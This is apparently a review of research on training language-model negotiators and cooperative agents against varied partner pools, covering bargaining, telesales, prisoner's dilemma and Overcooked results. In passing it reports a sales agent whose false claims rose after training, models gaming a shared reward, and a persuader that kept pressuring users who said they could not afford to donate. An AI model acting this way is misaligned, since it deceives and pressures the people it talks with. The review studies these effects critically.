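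Suppose an agent always demands 7 of the ten units. Its training partner accepts 80 per cent of the time, so the agent earns 5.6 on average. New partners accept half the time, so the agent earns 3.5 with them, and the mismatch is 2.1. Successful conversations are now 0.5/0.8 times as common as in training. The formula describes the loss precisely but doesn't explain why an agent came to rely on those conversations.

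The negotiation test used Deal or No Deal in its original form, with free conversation. The agents were versions of Qwen-3.5 with 9 billion parameters and were given no example negotiations before reinforcement learning. One trained against a frozen copy of its starting model, and another against a frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much stronger model. The two IB-RL agents trained with each other. Each agent then played 1,000 new scenarios with each test partner.

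A high agreement rate could mean that an agent gives too much away. Multiplying the rate by the agent's average score per deal gives its average score over all negotiations, counting failures as zero. A score of 1 would mean getting every item.

| Agent | With its training partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against frozen Qwen | 89.7% × 0.758 = 0.68 | 79.4% × 0.362 = 0.29 | 59.6% × 0.322 = 0.19 | 56.3% × 0.596 = 0.34 |
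| Trained against frozen DeepSeek | 86.4% × 0.612 = 0.53 | 88.4% × 0.591 = 0.52 | (its training partner) | 46.2% × 0.658 = 0.30 |
| First IB-RL agent | 97.4% × 0.561 = 0.55 | 94.8% × 0.587 = 0.56 | 98.4% × 0.575 = 0.57 | 71.9% × 0.699 = 0.50 |
| Second IB-RL agent | 97.4% × 0.811 = 0.79 | 92.9% × 0.673 = 0.63 | 92.7% × 0.617 = 0.57 | 70.6% × 0.697 = 0.49 |

The IB-RL agents reached agreement with the two held-out models 93 to 98 per cent of the time without conceding too much. GLM-5.2 is the fairest comparison because none of the four agents had trained with it. With that model, the IB-RL agents earned 0.56 and 0.63, compared with 0.52 for the better of the other two. The IB-RL agents also did slightly better with DeepSeek V4 Pro than the agent that had trained against it.

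The first IB-RL agent accepted slightly less per deal from DeepSeek, 0.575 compared with 0.612, but it closed 12 more deals in every 100. If the other deals were unchanged, the difference in total earnings implies that the extra deals were worth about 0.31 each, which is poor but much better than no deal. The lower average may therefore come from reaching deals in difficult negotiations that would otherwise have failed, not from conceding more in easy ones.

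The case against frozen partners is less general than it appears from the headline figures. The two agents trained with frozen partners reached agreement 86 to 90 per cent of the time with their training partner and 46 to 56 per cent of the time with copies of themselves. Wang, Cai and colleagues treat this drop as direct evidence of the mismatch but, as with Bully, it may have occurred only because two firm bargainers met.

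The results with GLM-5.2 are a better guide. The agent trained against frozen Qwen fell from 0.68 to 0.29, while the agent trained against frozen DeepSeek barely changed, going from 0.53 to 0.52. Training against a single frozen partner apparently prepared an agent well for this one unfamiliar counterpart, provided that the partner was a capable negotiator.

The Qwen-trained agent seems to have learned ways of dealing with its weak partner that were useless elsewhere. With DeepSeek it closed fewer deals than in training and also got less from each one, 0.322 compared with 0.758. Stubbornness doesn't seem to explain this, because an agent that just repeated a high demand would have lost deals but kept a high score on the ones it closed.

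### Rigid demands or private routines

The IB-RL agents also did about 26 percentage points worse with copies of themselves than with each other. Each copy may hold out for too much, or the pair may have developed a routine with two different roles, and two copies both try to play the same one.

When the two agents played each other, the second took 0.811 per deal and the first took 0.561. Yet each agent failed to reach a deal with its own copy at almost the same rate, 28 and 29 per cent. This slightly favours the explanation based on routines, because if excessive demands caused the failures, copies of the second agent should deadlock more often than copies of the first. Training together does not always produce such a routine, though. In the 4-billion-parameter version of the experiment, the two agents agreed with each other only 52 per cent of the time, less often than with their own copies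 or with either stranger.

Some negotiations may fail for reasons unrelated to bargaining. If a model's output is malformed, the software allows two more tries before recording no deal. The players must also state matching final splits. Models that start without examples have to learn these rules as well as how to negotiate, so part of IB-RL's advantage could come from making fewer procedural errors. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had no training for the task, reached a deal with a copy of itself only 75 per cent of the time. Sorting the failed negotiations into incompatible demands, contradictory final statements and formatting errors would show how much of the gain came from better-judged concessions.

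None of the test partners learned during the tests, so the experiment doesn't show whether a learning partner could exploit an IB-RL agent. The first agent earned almost as much from its training partner (0.55) as from the two strangers (0.56 and 0.57), which suggests that the uneven split within the pair did not come from the second agent learning to exploit the first. Training an exploiter against a frozen IB-RL agent would be a proper test of exploitability.

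### A pool of three frozen customers

The telesales task is closer to the team's own business. A sales agent calls someone who has shown interest in a car and tries to get permission to continue the conversation on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. The sales and customer models both learned from examples first, and the sales model's examples came from about 50,000 real calls. In the final test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 played the customer, with 500 profiles and three calls to each.

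The main measure is the share of profiles with at least one success in three calls. Wang, Cai and colleagues also report the shares with at least two successes and with all three. Adding the three shares and dividing by three gives the success rate per call.

| Training of the 9-billion-parameter sales agent | At least one success in three calls | Success rate per call |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 62.8% | 30% |
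| Pool of three frozen models | 64.2% | 32% |
| Frozen Qwen-3.5-9B | 78.8% | 43% |
| Frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.6% | 53% |
| IB-RL | 89.6% | 59% |

The pool contained DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the software picked one at random for each training prompt. Training with this pool was barely better than no reinforcement learning. Wang, Cai and colleagues suggest that what the agent learned from the other two customers interfered with what it learned from DeepSeek, with which it earned its highest average reward in training (0.41, compared with 0.34 and 0.33). They conclude that a variety of partners is no substitute for a partner that changes gradually.

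That conclusion goes further than one experiment can support. The team trained an agent against DeepSeek alone but not against GLM-5.2 or the larger Qwen alone. If either was a poor training partner, the pool may have failed because that model was in it, not because the pool was varied. Each partner also supplied only about a third of the practice. Partner quality mattered in unexpected ways: the 4-billion-parameter sales agent did worse after training against DeepSeek (22.4 per cent) than against a small Qwen model (37.2 per cent). The team tried the pool only in telesales, and training with a mixture of partners helped in other experiments, which the next section covers.

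Telesales also differs from bargaining in what the customer wants. IB-RL rewarded the customer model for behaving realistically and making sensible decisions, not for getting a good deal, so the sales agent never faced a customer trying to exploit it. The agent became more successful, but its rate of false claims rose from 2.5 per cent before reinforcement learning to 8.5 per cent after IB-RL, about the same as for the agent trained on the pool.

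The two models needed separate rewards. When they shared one, they developed habits that raised it without persuading anybody, and success with the held-out customer fell to 38.0 per cent. Success was 78.8 per cent when the rewards were separate but the software compared all the scores in one group, which was no better than training against the frozen Qwen.

Joint training was also fragile. Without past versions and staggered updates, the sales agent's reward began to fall after about 25 rounds and its messages turned into repetitive templates. The team stopped the run at round 39 of a planned 90. They had removed both measures at once because testing them separately would have taken too many resources, so either one alone might have been enough to prevent the decline.

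Even the full method may not prevent forgetting. During IB-RL training, the team repeatedly tested the sales agent on a fixed simulated customer, and its success rate rose and then fell. Wang, Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent was following its changing partner instead of memorising a fixed one. The agent could equally have been getting worse with a partner it used to handle, which is the problem AlphaStar's league was built to solve. The final results with GPT-5.5 show that the agent still did well with an unfamiliar customer, but not why. Training a new sales agent against frozen saved versions of the customer, in random order, would show whether it needs a partner that adapts to it or just many similar partners.

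## Mixed pools of unfamiliar partners

The telesales agent gained almost nothing from its pool of three frozen models. But an agent can learn three partners one by one. In a much more varied pool, it has to work out whom it is facing during each game. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google in such a pool in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Each agent's reward was only its own score, yet the agents learned to cooperate with each other.

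The game was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, played over 100 rounds. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, so each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. In a single round, a player always earns more by defecting. Over many rounds, players can reward or punish what their partners did earlier, so cooperating can also be worthwhile.

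Each learning agent played half its games with another learner and half with a random strategy. A random strategy consisted of five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The learner received no information about which kind of partner it had. It was a small neural network with a memory of the whole game. Its weights stayed fixed during play, so if it changed its behaviour within a game, it was responding to what it had seen.

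Weis and colleagues tried two learning methods, and both led to cooperation between learners. The first, a standard method, reinforces choices that turn out better than expected. The second trains the network to predict the rest of the game and favours moves with high predicted scores.

### How extortion can end in cooperation

To find out why, the researchers first trained an agent against random strategies alone, then matched it with particular fixed strategies. Within each game, the agent worked towards the best response to the strategy it faced. The best response to most random strategies is to defect throughout, because cooperating benefits the agent only if it makes the partner sufficiently more likely to cooperate later. But some partners, such as one that copies the agent's last move, reward cooperation, so the agent has a reason to find out which kind it is facing.

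The researchers then froze this adaptive agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, cooperating just enough to keep its partner cooperating while taking the larger share. Suppose an extorter answers cooperation with cooperation 60 per cent of the time and always answers defection with defection. A partner that always cooperates gives up 1 and receives 1.2 on average, a net gain of 0.2 a round. If it defects instead, it soon earns nothing. The partner therefore does best to keep cooperating, which earns the extorter 1.4 a round. The flexible bargainer in the ten-unit game has the same weakness.

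With the standard learning method, the extorter earned about 1.25 points a round, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation, while its partner earned at most 0.5. With the predictive method, the extorter earned only about 0.9, though still more than its partner. Either the second partner was harder to exploit or its exploiter was less skilful, and the experiment cannot show which.

In the third stage, two extorters trained against each other. If two copies of the 60 per cent extorter never changed, their cooperation would die out, because each would reciprocate only some of the time. But each would earn more by cooperating more, for the same reason that the extorter's victim did. In the experiment, cooperation rose both within games and over training, though under the standard method some pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

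The mixed pool combines these pressures. The random strategies keep the agents adaptive, which gives other learners an incentive to extort them, and the attempts at extortion push both sides towards cooperation. Games from partway through training fit this account. The learners first tried to extort each other and then cooperated more, but they defected heavily against random strategies that did not reciprocate.

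In two further experiments, the learners ended in mutual defection. In the first, they trained only with each other. In the second, the random strategies stayed in the pool, but the software revealed the partner's identity at the start, giving either the strategy's probabilities or a row of zeros for another learner. An agent with this information no longer has to watch how its partner behaves. It can respond well to every random strategy without becoming responsive to other learners, so they cannot extort it.

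Renting and colleagues' negotiator did worse with a wider pool, but it did not see every move, whereas Weis and colleagues' agents did. A varied pool can teach an agent to adapt only if the agent has enough evidence about its partners.

It is not fully clear how the finished agents would treat strangers, because Weis and colleagues report no games between learners from separate runs and did not train a new exploiter against the finished cooperators. They also report only one mixture, so it is unclear how large a share of random partners the effect needs. Earlier methods, covered in a later section, had produced cooperation by letting agents directly influence their partners' learning. The advance here is that ordinary reinforcement learning was enough once the pool was varied.

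### From one cooperative outcome to many splits

In the prisoner's dilemma, full cooperation produces the largest total, 2 points a round, and taking more than an equal share reduces it. Compared with full cooperation, the 60 per cent extorter gains 0.4 and its partner loses 0.8. Dividing a surplus unequally need not reduce the total. In the ten-unit game, a 7–3 split and a 5–5 split both use all ten units, so one side gains exactly what the other loses. Pressure from both sides might therefore teach two bargainers to avoid deadlock without moving them towards any particular split, and separate runs could still settle on incompatible splits.

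The agents would also need time to learn about each other. One hundred rounds give an agent plenty of chances to test a partner's reactions, but the buyer trained on Amazon listings could send only six messages. Bargainers would probably have to meet the same partner repeatedly, or negotiate long enough to see how it responds to small concessions.

The pool would need some partners that reciprocate concessions, like Faratin and colleagues' imitative agents. The learners would also have to try conceding often enough for training to reinforce it.

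Finally, both learners would have to stay adaptable. Mutual extortion leads to cooperation because each side responds to the other's pressure. A partner that barely changes, like Bully in the game of Chicken, can keep the larger share indefinitely.

A direct test could use a repeated version of the ten-unit game. Half the partners would be other learners, and half would be simple bargainers with randomly chosen opening demands, rates of concession and tendencies to imitate. Cross-play between separate runs would show whether the agents had learned compatible splits, and testing them against a new exploiter would show whether they could still be exploited.

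### Making partners that differ in useful ways

Five random numbers are enough to define a partner in the prisoner's dilemma. This shortcut doesn't work for negotiation in ordinary language, where a randomly behaving partner would mostly produce nonsense. Most research on how to build a useful pool comes from cooperative games, especially Overcooked, where two cooks must divide the work of making and serving soup.

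The usual starting point is Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021. The designer trains several agents by self-play from different random starts and saves copies of each early, midway and late in training. The copies range from clumsy to skilled, and separate runs may develop different conventions. A new agent then trains against all the frozen copies. The "diverse" buyers in the multi-buyer market study lacked this variety between runs.

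Later methods try to create differences deliberately. Maximum Entropy Population-based Training (MEP) rewards the population for less predictable behaviour. CoMeDi trains each new partner to score badly with the existing ones, which encourages incompatible conventions. E3T needs no separate population. It builds partners by mixing the agent's own policy with a random one, according to *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026). Weis and colleagues also combined learned and random behaviour, but kept them in separate partners.

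Partners can behave differently without requiring anything different from the agent. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two cooks who take different routes through the kitchen but both only carry onions. In its Overcooked experiment, almost all the partners produced by Fictitious Co-Play mostly fetched onions, so the agent trained with them never learned to put an onion in a pot. It scored zero with a held-out partner that left that job to others. The bargaining equivalent would be a pool whose members use different arguments but all give way at the same price.

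PopGen uses a language model to write many short descriptions of how a partner might behave and select the best. The same model turns each description into a program and checks screenshots of play to see whether the program behaves as described. A second model suggests corrections. This check would also be useful in bargaining, since a partner told to be tough may not act tough. The researchers tested the trained agents with scripted partners that they had specified in advance without a language model. The table gives each agent's average score with the held-out partner it handled worst.

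| Source of training partners | Choosing a meeting point | Collecting food | Hunting | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 1.41 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 31.2 |
| CoMeDi | 1.40 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 11.2 |
| MEP | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 2.3 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.00 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.0 |
| Self-play agents from several runs | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 0.0 |

PopGen's lead is less secure than it looks, because it nearly ties with CoMeDi in the first game and its Overcooked score has a standard deviation of 44.6 across five runs. One or two good runs probably account for much of the Overcooked average. Fictitious Co-Play's poor results are clearer, because in two of the four games its agents achieved nothing with at least one partner.

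Teiletche and colleagues also varied the number of distinct training partners in Overcooked while keeping the amount of training fixed. Every agent trained with only one or two partners failed completely with at least one held-out partner. The worst-case score jumped with three training partners, and the average score levelled off after four. A few well-chosen partners may therefore be enough, though Overcooked has only a handful of jobs to divide, and bargaining may have more kinds of partner worth learning about.

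More diversity in a training pool does not always help. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind*, produced the most behaviourally diverse Overcooked population they had measured, and agents trained with it coordinated worse with new partners. None of the diversity measures they tried was a good predictor of success with new partners, so a high diversity score alone is poor evidence that a training pool is good. Populations worked better when they helped the agent learn to model its partners. PopGen's results are compatible with this, because its selection step removes unrealistic behaviour and its partners differ in which jobs they leave undone.

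The strongest recent evidence with people comes from *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Its method, CECP, trains the partners in many kitchens and saves copies of them at several stages of training, as in Fictitious Co-Play. The final agent trains with these partners across many kitchens while learning to predict what will happen next, which requires it to anticipate its partner.

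In Overcooked games with 73 people, CECP scored higher on average than five other methods, including Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and CoMeDi. Participants also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. CECP had not trained in the test kitchens, although the methods trained in a single kitchen had. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered CECP's scores with separately trained agents, so the varied pool does not account for all of its performance.

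A simpler experiment separated the effect of new situations from that of new partners. Two agents had to meet at one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions coped well with new positions but did worse with unfamiliar partners. When both the positions and the partner were new, they scored about half as much as CECP. Varying the task had not stopped them from forming private conventions. Bargaining studies that train on hundreds of products with one seller risk the same problem, because varying the products does not replace training with different sellers.

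In all these games both players want the same result, so a partner has nothing to gain by misleading the agent. The methods can teach an agent to adapt, but they give it no practice with a partner that exploits its adaptability. A bargainer trained this way might resemble the agent that Weis and colleagues froze in their second stage, which responded well to fixed partners but could be extorted by a partner that was still learning.

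### Adapting to a partner outside the pool

No pool can prepare an agent for every partner, because no negotiation policy is best against all of them. Liu and colleagues at Google prove this by designing a partner around the policy's habits. The partner accepts an offer only if the offer comes with the opening message the policy is least likely to send and doesn't leave the partner worse off. Otherwise, it rejects the offer and ends the negotiation. An agent that knew the right message could take the entire surplus. If there are 1,000 possible messages, the policy sends the right one at most once in 1,000 attempts, so it earns at most a thousandth of that surplus.

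Nobody is likely to negotiate like this, but the example shows that an agent can adapt only if it gets a second chance. Even then, it loses some reward while learning about its partner. *ROTATE* (2025), a method that generates training partners by looking for high regret, gives the example of two teammates, one that always fetches the first of two objects and one that always fetches the second. Any policy must have some regret with at least one of them. In the ten-unit game, the flexible bargainer's regret with a tough partner is only 0.3, which it loses in the first round by finding out that the partner will refuse.

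Language models don't automatically do better when they negotiate with the same partner repeatedly. Liu and colleagues had two copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate with each other 20 times, with access to the results of their earlier negotiations. They repeated this for all 49 pairings of seven negotiating styles, each set by a prompt. In most pairings, an agent's reward in the last five negotiations was about the same as in the first five.

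The researchers improved on this without further training. Before each message, the agent generates five strategies and drafts a message for each. The software then simulates how the rest of the conversation might go after each draft, using another model to imitate the counterpart's behaviour in earlier negotiations. The agent sends the draft that led to the best simulated result. With models from three other families, this method raised the average reward in all 12 combinations of model, game and role.

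The method also did well against opponents that used other techniques to adapt. When the simulated counterpart is unsure how the real one would respond, it is instructed to assume the outcome that favours the agent. This encourages the agent to try ambitious offers, but could lead it to underestimate the risk of deadlock. The simulation also relies on past behaviour, so a counterpart that expected to meet the agent again could gain by acting tough in early negotiations.

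### Knowing what a partner wants

An agent can also understand its partner and still concede badly. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a large Qwen3 model negotiate a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. Each side had its own priorities, and in some negotiations the prompt gave one or both sides a ranked summary of what the other wanted.

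The agents clearly took in this information, since by the midpoint of the negotiation, informed buyers' reasoning identified the seller's main preferences with an accuracy above 0.7. Agents without the summary also did better than chance, so they had inferred something about those preferences from the conversation.

Informing only the seller made the seller worse off without clearly benefiting the buyer. The share of negotiations that failed rose from 13 to 22 per cent. On a scale where 0 is the worst acceptable contract and 1 is the ideal one, with failures counted as 0, the seller's average fell from 0.39 to 0.31 and the buyer's barely changed, from 0.57 to 0.56. Among completed deals alone, the buyer's average rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402.

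In their offers, sellers moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted without getting anything in return. Sellers that gave up their preferred car model or interior got nearly the same price as those that did not, within $1,000 on average. The first price that either side mentioned was a much better predictor of the final price than how much the two sides cared about price. A well-judged concession would have used what the seller knew to trade something it valued little for something it valued more.

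Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. Among informed agents, this raised the failure rate from 13 to 20 per cent and did not make the deals more efficient. Individual offers looked like sensible trades, but the two sides' proposals did not build on each other.

These models had no training in this game, whereas Weis and colleagues' agents could raise their reward only by acting on what they learned about a partner. The car experiment is therefore evidence against relying on prompts, but it doesn't show whether training in a varied pool would fix the problem. It does show that researchers should test whether an agent recognizes what its partner is like separately from whether it uses that knowledge, because an agent that correctly describes its partner as tough may still concede too much or at the wrong moment.

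### Partners that behave like people

Many training pools for language models consist of other language models playing human roles. These models' training as assistants makes them unusually clear and cooperative. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, measured the effect on a set of service tasks. A GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with real people, and 82 to 84 per cent of the time when one of three leading models played the user. An agent trained with such partners would get far too little practice with difficult ones.

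Phan and colleagues at Meta trained a model specifically to act as a user. They started with a large collection of human conversations, then added 2,155 in which people had recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. From these they identified 13 kinds of realistic behaviour. For example, users judge answers by standards they never mentioned, add requirements after the agent has made progress, or refuse to answer a clarifying question. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for producing these behaviours naturally and at suitable moments.

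The resulting simulator, MIMESIS, was a better training partner than GPT-5.5. The researchers trained one agent with each and tested both agents with nine simulated users that were new to them. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 across eight sets of tasks, compared with 26.1 for the other agent. Using the simulator's private thoughts as coaching during training raised the average to 31.1. MIMESIS is a single frozen model, so one partner with a wide enough range of behaviour can provide some of the benefits of a pool.

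The agents' final tests used only simulated users, so the gain with real people remains uncertain. MIMESIS also learned to behave like someone seeking help and was not rewarded for getting a better deal from the agent. Some of its habits, especially adding demands late and presenting false claims as fact, would be useful practice for a bargainer. But a human counterpart who discovers that such a tactic works will use it again, which the frozen simulator was not trained to do.

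## The order in which tough and soft partners are introduced

A training pool can contain all the right partners and still teach the wrong habits if the agent meets them in an unhelpful order. This is partly because group-relative training learns from a group of attempts only when they earn different rewards. Suppose an agent negotiates with the same hardliner eight times, and each attempt ends in a deal with probability p. The chance that the group contains at least one deal is

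1 − (1 − p)⁸

If p, the chance that an attempt ends in agreement, is 2 per cent, about 15 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain at least one agreement. The rest contain only deadlocks and leave the agent unchanged. If p is 40 per cent, about 98 per cent of groups contain an agreement. Soft partners rarely leave the agent unchanged, because even when all eight attempts end in agreement, the terms usually differ and the agent learns to repeat its higher demands.

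This seems to favour starting with soft partners, but p depends on the agent as well as the partner. Suppose an untrained agent in the ten-unit game asks for 3 in 40 per cent of its attempts and for 7 in the rest. Almost every group with a hardliner will then contain a deal. If the agent trains with soft partners first, asking for 7 always earns more, so it rarely asks for 3. Once it asks for 3 in only 2 per cent of attempts, it can learn very little from hardliners.

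The best starting partners may therefore depend on the model's initial habits. A model that gives way easily could learn from hardliners from the start, while one that refuses everything may need softer partners first. A deadlock phase can also occur without the designer introducing hardliners. The buyer that Liu, Chen and colleagues trained went through one with a single unchanging seller.

### Three ways to choose the next partner

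An easy-to-hard schedule needs a measure of difficulty. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for negotiating agents, scores the difficulty of each negotiation before it begins. When a deal is possible, the score rises if the range of acceptable prices is narrow, the counterpart is demanding, the deadline is short or the agent is under more time pressure than its counterpart. A designer could use this score to rank partners, but a fixed ranking would miss changes in what the agent finds difficult. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) describes a schedule for reasoning tasks that re-estimates difficulty as the model changes.

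A schedule can also depend on the agent's progress. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) introduces stronger opponents whenever the agent's win rate against a fixed, rule-based opponent passes a threshold. It also caps the average difficulty so that the agent doesn't face overwhelming opponents too early. A bargaining version would need to track the prices the agent agrees to as well as whether it reaches deals.

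Another approach starts with the most difficult partners, those with whom the agent earns least. AlphaStar's sampling rule is similar but measures difficulty by win rate. A third approach favours partners with whom the agent has the highest regret, the gap between what it earned and the most it could have earned with that partner. The table gives earnings and regret for the three policies in the ten-unit game.

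| Agent's policy | Earned with a soft partner | Earned with a tough partner | Regret with a soft partner | Regret with a tough partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 7, never move | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Demand 3, never move | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Open at 7, drop to 3 if refused | 7 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.3 |

Sampling partners by low payoff and sampling them by high regret can favor opposite kinds of partner. An agent that takes 3 units from everyone earns the same from tough and soft partners, but its average with tough partners drops below 3 if a few of those negotiations fail by accident. Sampling by low payoff then gives it more tough partners, although it already makes the right demand with them. Sampling by regret gives it soft partners, from whom it could get 4 more units every time.

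Regret can also distinguish a bluffer from a real hardliner. Suppose a soft partner bluffs by refusing the first demand for 7, but would accept the same demand a round later. The flexible agent drops to 3 and earns 2.7, as it would with a hardliner. It would have earned 6.3 by repeating its demand, so its regret is 3.6 with the bluffer and 0.3 with the hardliner. A regret-based schedule would therefore give it more practice with bluffers, if the pool contains any.

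Sampling partners by regret requires estimating the most an agent could earn with each partner, usually by training another agent specifically for that partner. Like AlphaStar's rule, it can also make a rigid agent alternate between demanding 7 and asking for 3.

### Low payoff against high regret

*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) compared two rules for adjusting the mixture of partners during training. One shifted the mixture towards partners with whom the agent earned the lowest payoff, and the other towards those with whom it had the highest regret. The paper also included training with an equal mixture. The agents played a three-round prisoner's dilemma with copies of themselves and with nine fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move. In testing, they played with 512 new strategies that resembled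 the training ones.

| Training mixture | Average score | Score with the worst partner | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest payoff | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Highest regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Equal shares | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |

The lowest-payoff rule ended up giving the agent only the partner that always defects. The agent learned to defect and had no practice with partners that would have cooperated. Its highest regret, 9, is the difference between the 12 points from three rounds of mutual cooperation and the 3 points from three rounds of mutual defection. It still had the best average with the new strategies, probably because many of them behaved partly at random and did not reliably punish defection.

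In a cooking game, sampling by low payoff did better, averaging a score of 196 with new partners, compared with 172 for regret and 151 for equal shares, though each figure comes from only three training runs per kitchen. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) also found that scores were a better guide than regret for choosing training cases in a cooperative task. When two cooks share a reward, a low score with a competent partner usually means that they could do better together, whereas in bargaining a low payoff may be all that the partner will ever allow.

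*MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) used regret to choose the opponent and the game level together. It keeps frozen copies of the agent from earlier in training and, for each copy, a list of the levels on which the agent's estimated regret against that copy was highest. It usually picks the copy whose list contains the highest regret, then either trains the agent on a level from that list or tries out a random new one. If the new level produces enough regret, it is added to the list.

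It matters to choose the partner and the situation together because a partner may be instructive in one situation and useless in another. A seller who insists on a gain of $30 leaves the buyer $10 when the surplus is $40, but when the surplus is $25, no deal is possible and the buyer's regret is zero whatever it does.

Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO in laser tag and car racing, on 13 arenas and 21 Formula 1 tracks designed by people. Its agents did better than those trained with six combinations of simpler methods for choosing opponents and levels. On a smaller set of levels, they even beat agents trained only on those levels. But both games are contests, and the researchers left games with partly shared interests to future work.

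*ROTATE* trains new partners instead of choosing among old copies. In each cycle, it freezes the agent, trains a partner with whom the agent has high regret, and adds that partner to a store. It then trains the agent with partners drawn equally often from the whole store.

A partner trained only to cause regret may learn to ruin the game whenever the agent departs from one routine. ROTATE therefore also rewards the partner for how well it could do with its ideal teammate, including from positions the agent has led it into. In a small game where either player could end play at a loss to both, partners trained to maximise regret measured only from the start of the game were almost certain to end play in over a third of positions, whereas ROTATE's partners almost never did.

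ROTATE's agents earned the highest average score with held-out teammates in five of six cooperative tasks. In the sixth, a kitchen where each cook can make meals alone, the best method was one that trained partners to minimise the agent's score. That method performed worst in the two tasks where success depended most on coordination.

This seems to conflict with Villin and colleagues' cooking results, but they selected low-scoring partners from a pool that had already learned to cook. The rival method to ROTATE trained partners from scratch to produce low scores, which rewards sabotage. Choosing the most difficult partner from a sensible pool is evidently much safer than training one to be as difficult as possible.

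### Simulated users that learn to resist

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, trained an agent and its simulated users in turn, so that the users could become more resistant as the agent improved. Their main task was persuading somebody to donate to the charity Save the Children. Both sides first learned to imitate human conversations. They then took turns at group-relative training, starting with the agent, and each practised with a frozen version of the other.

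A separate model estimates the user's beliefs, desires and intentions after each exchange, along with numerical ratings of qualities such as receptiveness. The software compares this state with the user's starting point and with a target state in which the user intends to donate. The agent earns reward for moving the user towards the target and loses some for misjudging the user's state. The user's reward for each reply is

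r = −Δs + 0.5q

where Δs is the progress towards donating, on a scale where 0 is the starting point and 1 is the target. The value of q is 1 if a language-model judge considers the reply rational and −1 if not. (It is 0 if the judge's answer is unreadable.) The judge's instructions treat it as rational to change one's mind when given a concrete, honest reason and to resist otherwise.

If a good argument moves the user 0.3 of the way towards donating and the judge rates the reply rational, the user's reward is −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2. If the user refuses to move, the reward is 0.5 when the judge rates the refusal rational and −0.5 when it doesn't. The user therefore does best to refuse whenever the judge would rate the refusal rational, so the judge's standards largely determine how tough the user becomes. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 91.8 per cent of the 425 replies they classified.

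The researchers tested a 4-billion-parameter agent in 99 conversations of up to eight exchanges. It obtained a donation from the resistant user in 78.8 per cent of them, compared with 57.6 per cent for an agent that had only imitated people. With a user that only imitated people, the rates were 85.9 and 61.6 per cent. Across three simulated users, the trained agent's lowest success rate was 73.7 per cent and the imitation-only agent's was 54.5 per cent.

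Training does not explain all of this gain. During the tests, the software also gave the trained agent guidance on how to open the conversation and when to press for a decision. The researchers tested the guidance and the training separately, which gave four success rates with the resistant user.

| Agent | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| No training against resisting users | 57.6% | 61.6% |
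| Trained against resisting users | 62.6% | 78.8% |

Training without guidance added only five percentage points, and the large gain appeared only when training and guidance were combined. The study also lacks the comparison its title implies, an agent given the same reinforcement learning with users that stay soft. It therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the users' resistance rather than from extra practice.

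### How far persuasion resembles bargaining

Researchers often group charity persuasion and price negotiation together. *Strength Lies in Differences!* (2024), for example, tested agents on both, using simulated users instructed to resist. In either task, an agent has to judge whether a refusal is final. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues examined their agent's 21 failures with the resistant user, they found repeated pressure in 10 and financial constraints in 8. The agent kept asking some users to give even after they had clearly said they could not afford to.

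But a charity persuader has nothing to concede. It succeeds if the other person agrees to donate, and the study did not measure the amount. A bargainer can nearly always get agreement by accepting worse terms, so a higher success rate may just mean it gives more away. Training against resisting users could therefore make a bargainer more submissive, even if it makes a persuader more skilful.

The method carried over poorly to the researchers' one bargaining task. The agent played a buyer in the Craigslist price-haggling game against a seller trained to resist. For this task, the researchers set the weight on rationality to zero, so the seller's reward came entirely from preventing progress towards a deal. Yet the trained seller accepted prices that favoured the buyer more often than a seller that only imitated people did. The researchers therefore labelled the imitator the "hard" seller and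 the trained one the "soft" seller.

With the hard seller, the trained 4-billion-parameter buyer succeeded in 62.1 per cent of negotiations, compared with 55.8 per cent for an imitator. Success meant any deal in which the buyer scored at least zero, the score for paying the seller's own reference price. The study does not report how the buyer and seller divided the surplus, so it is unclear whether the buyer conceded well or merely more often.

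### Forgetting earlier partners

No published study appears to have varied only the order in which a negotiating agent meets its partners. In the charity experiment, the users changed during training, but nobody tried the same users in a different order. The case for introducing partners in stages therefore rests on arguments like the one about groups of eight and on results from other tasks.

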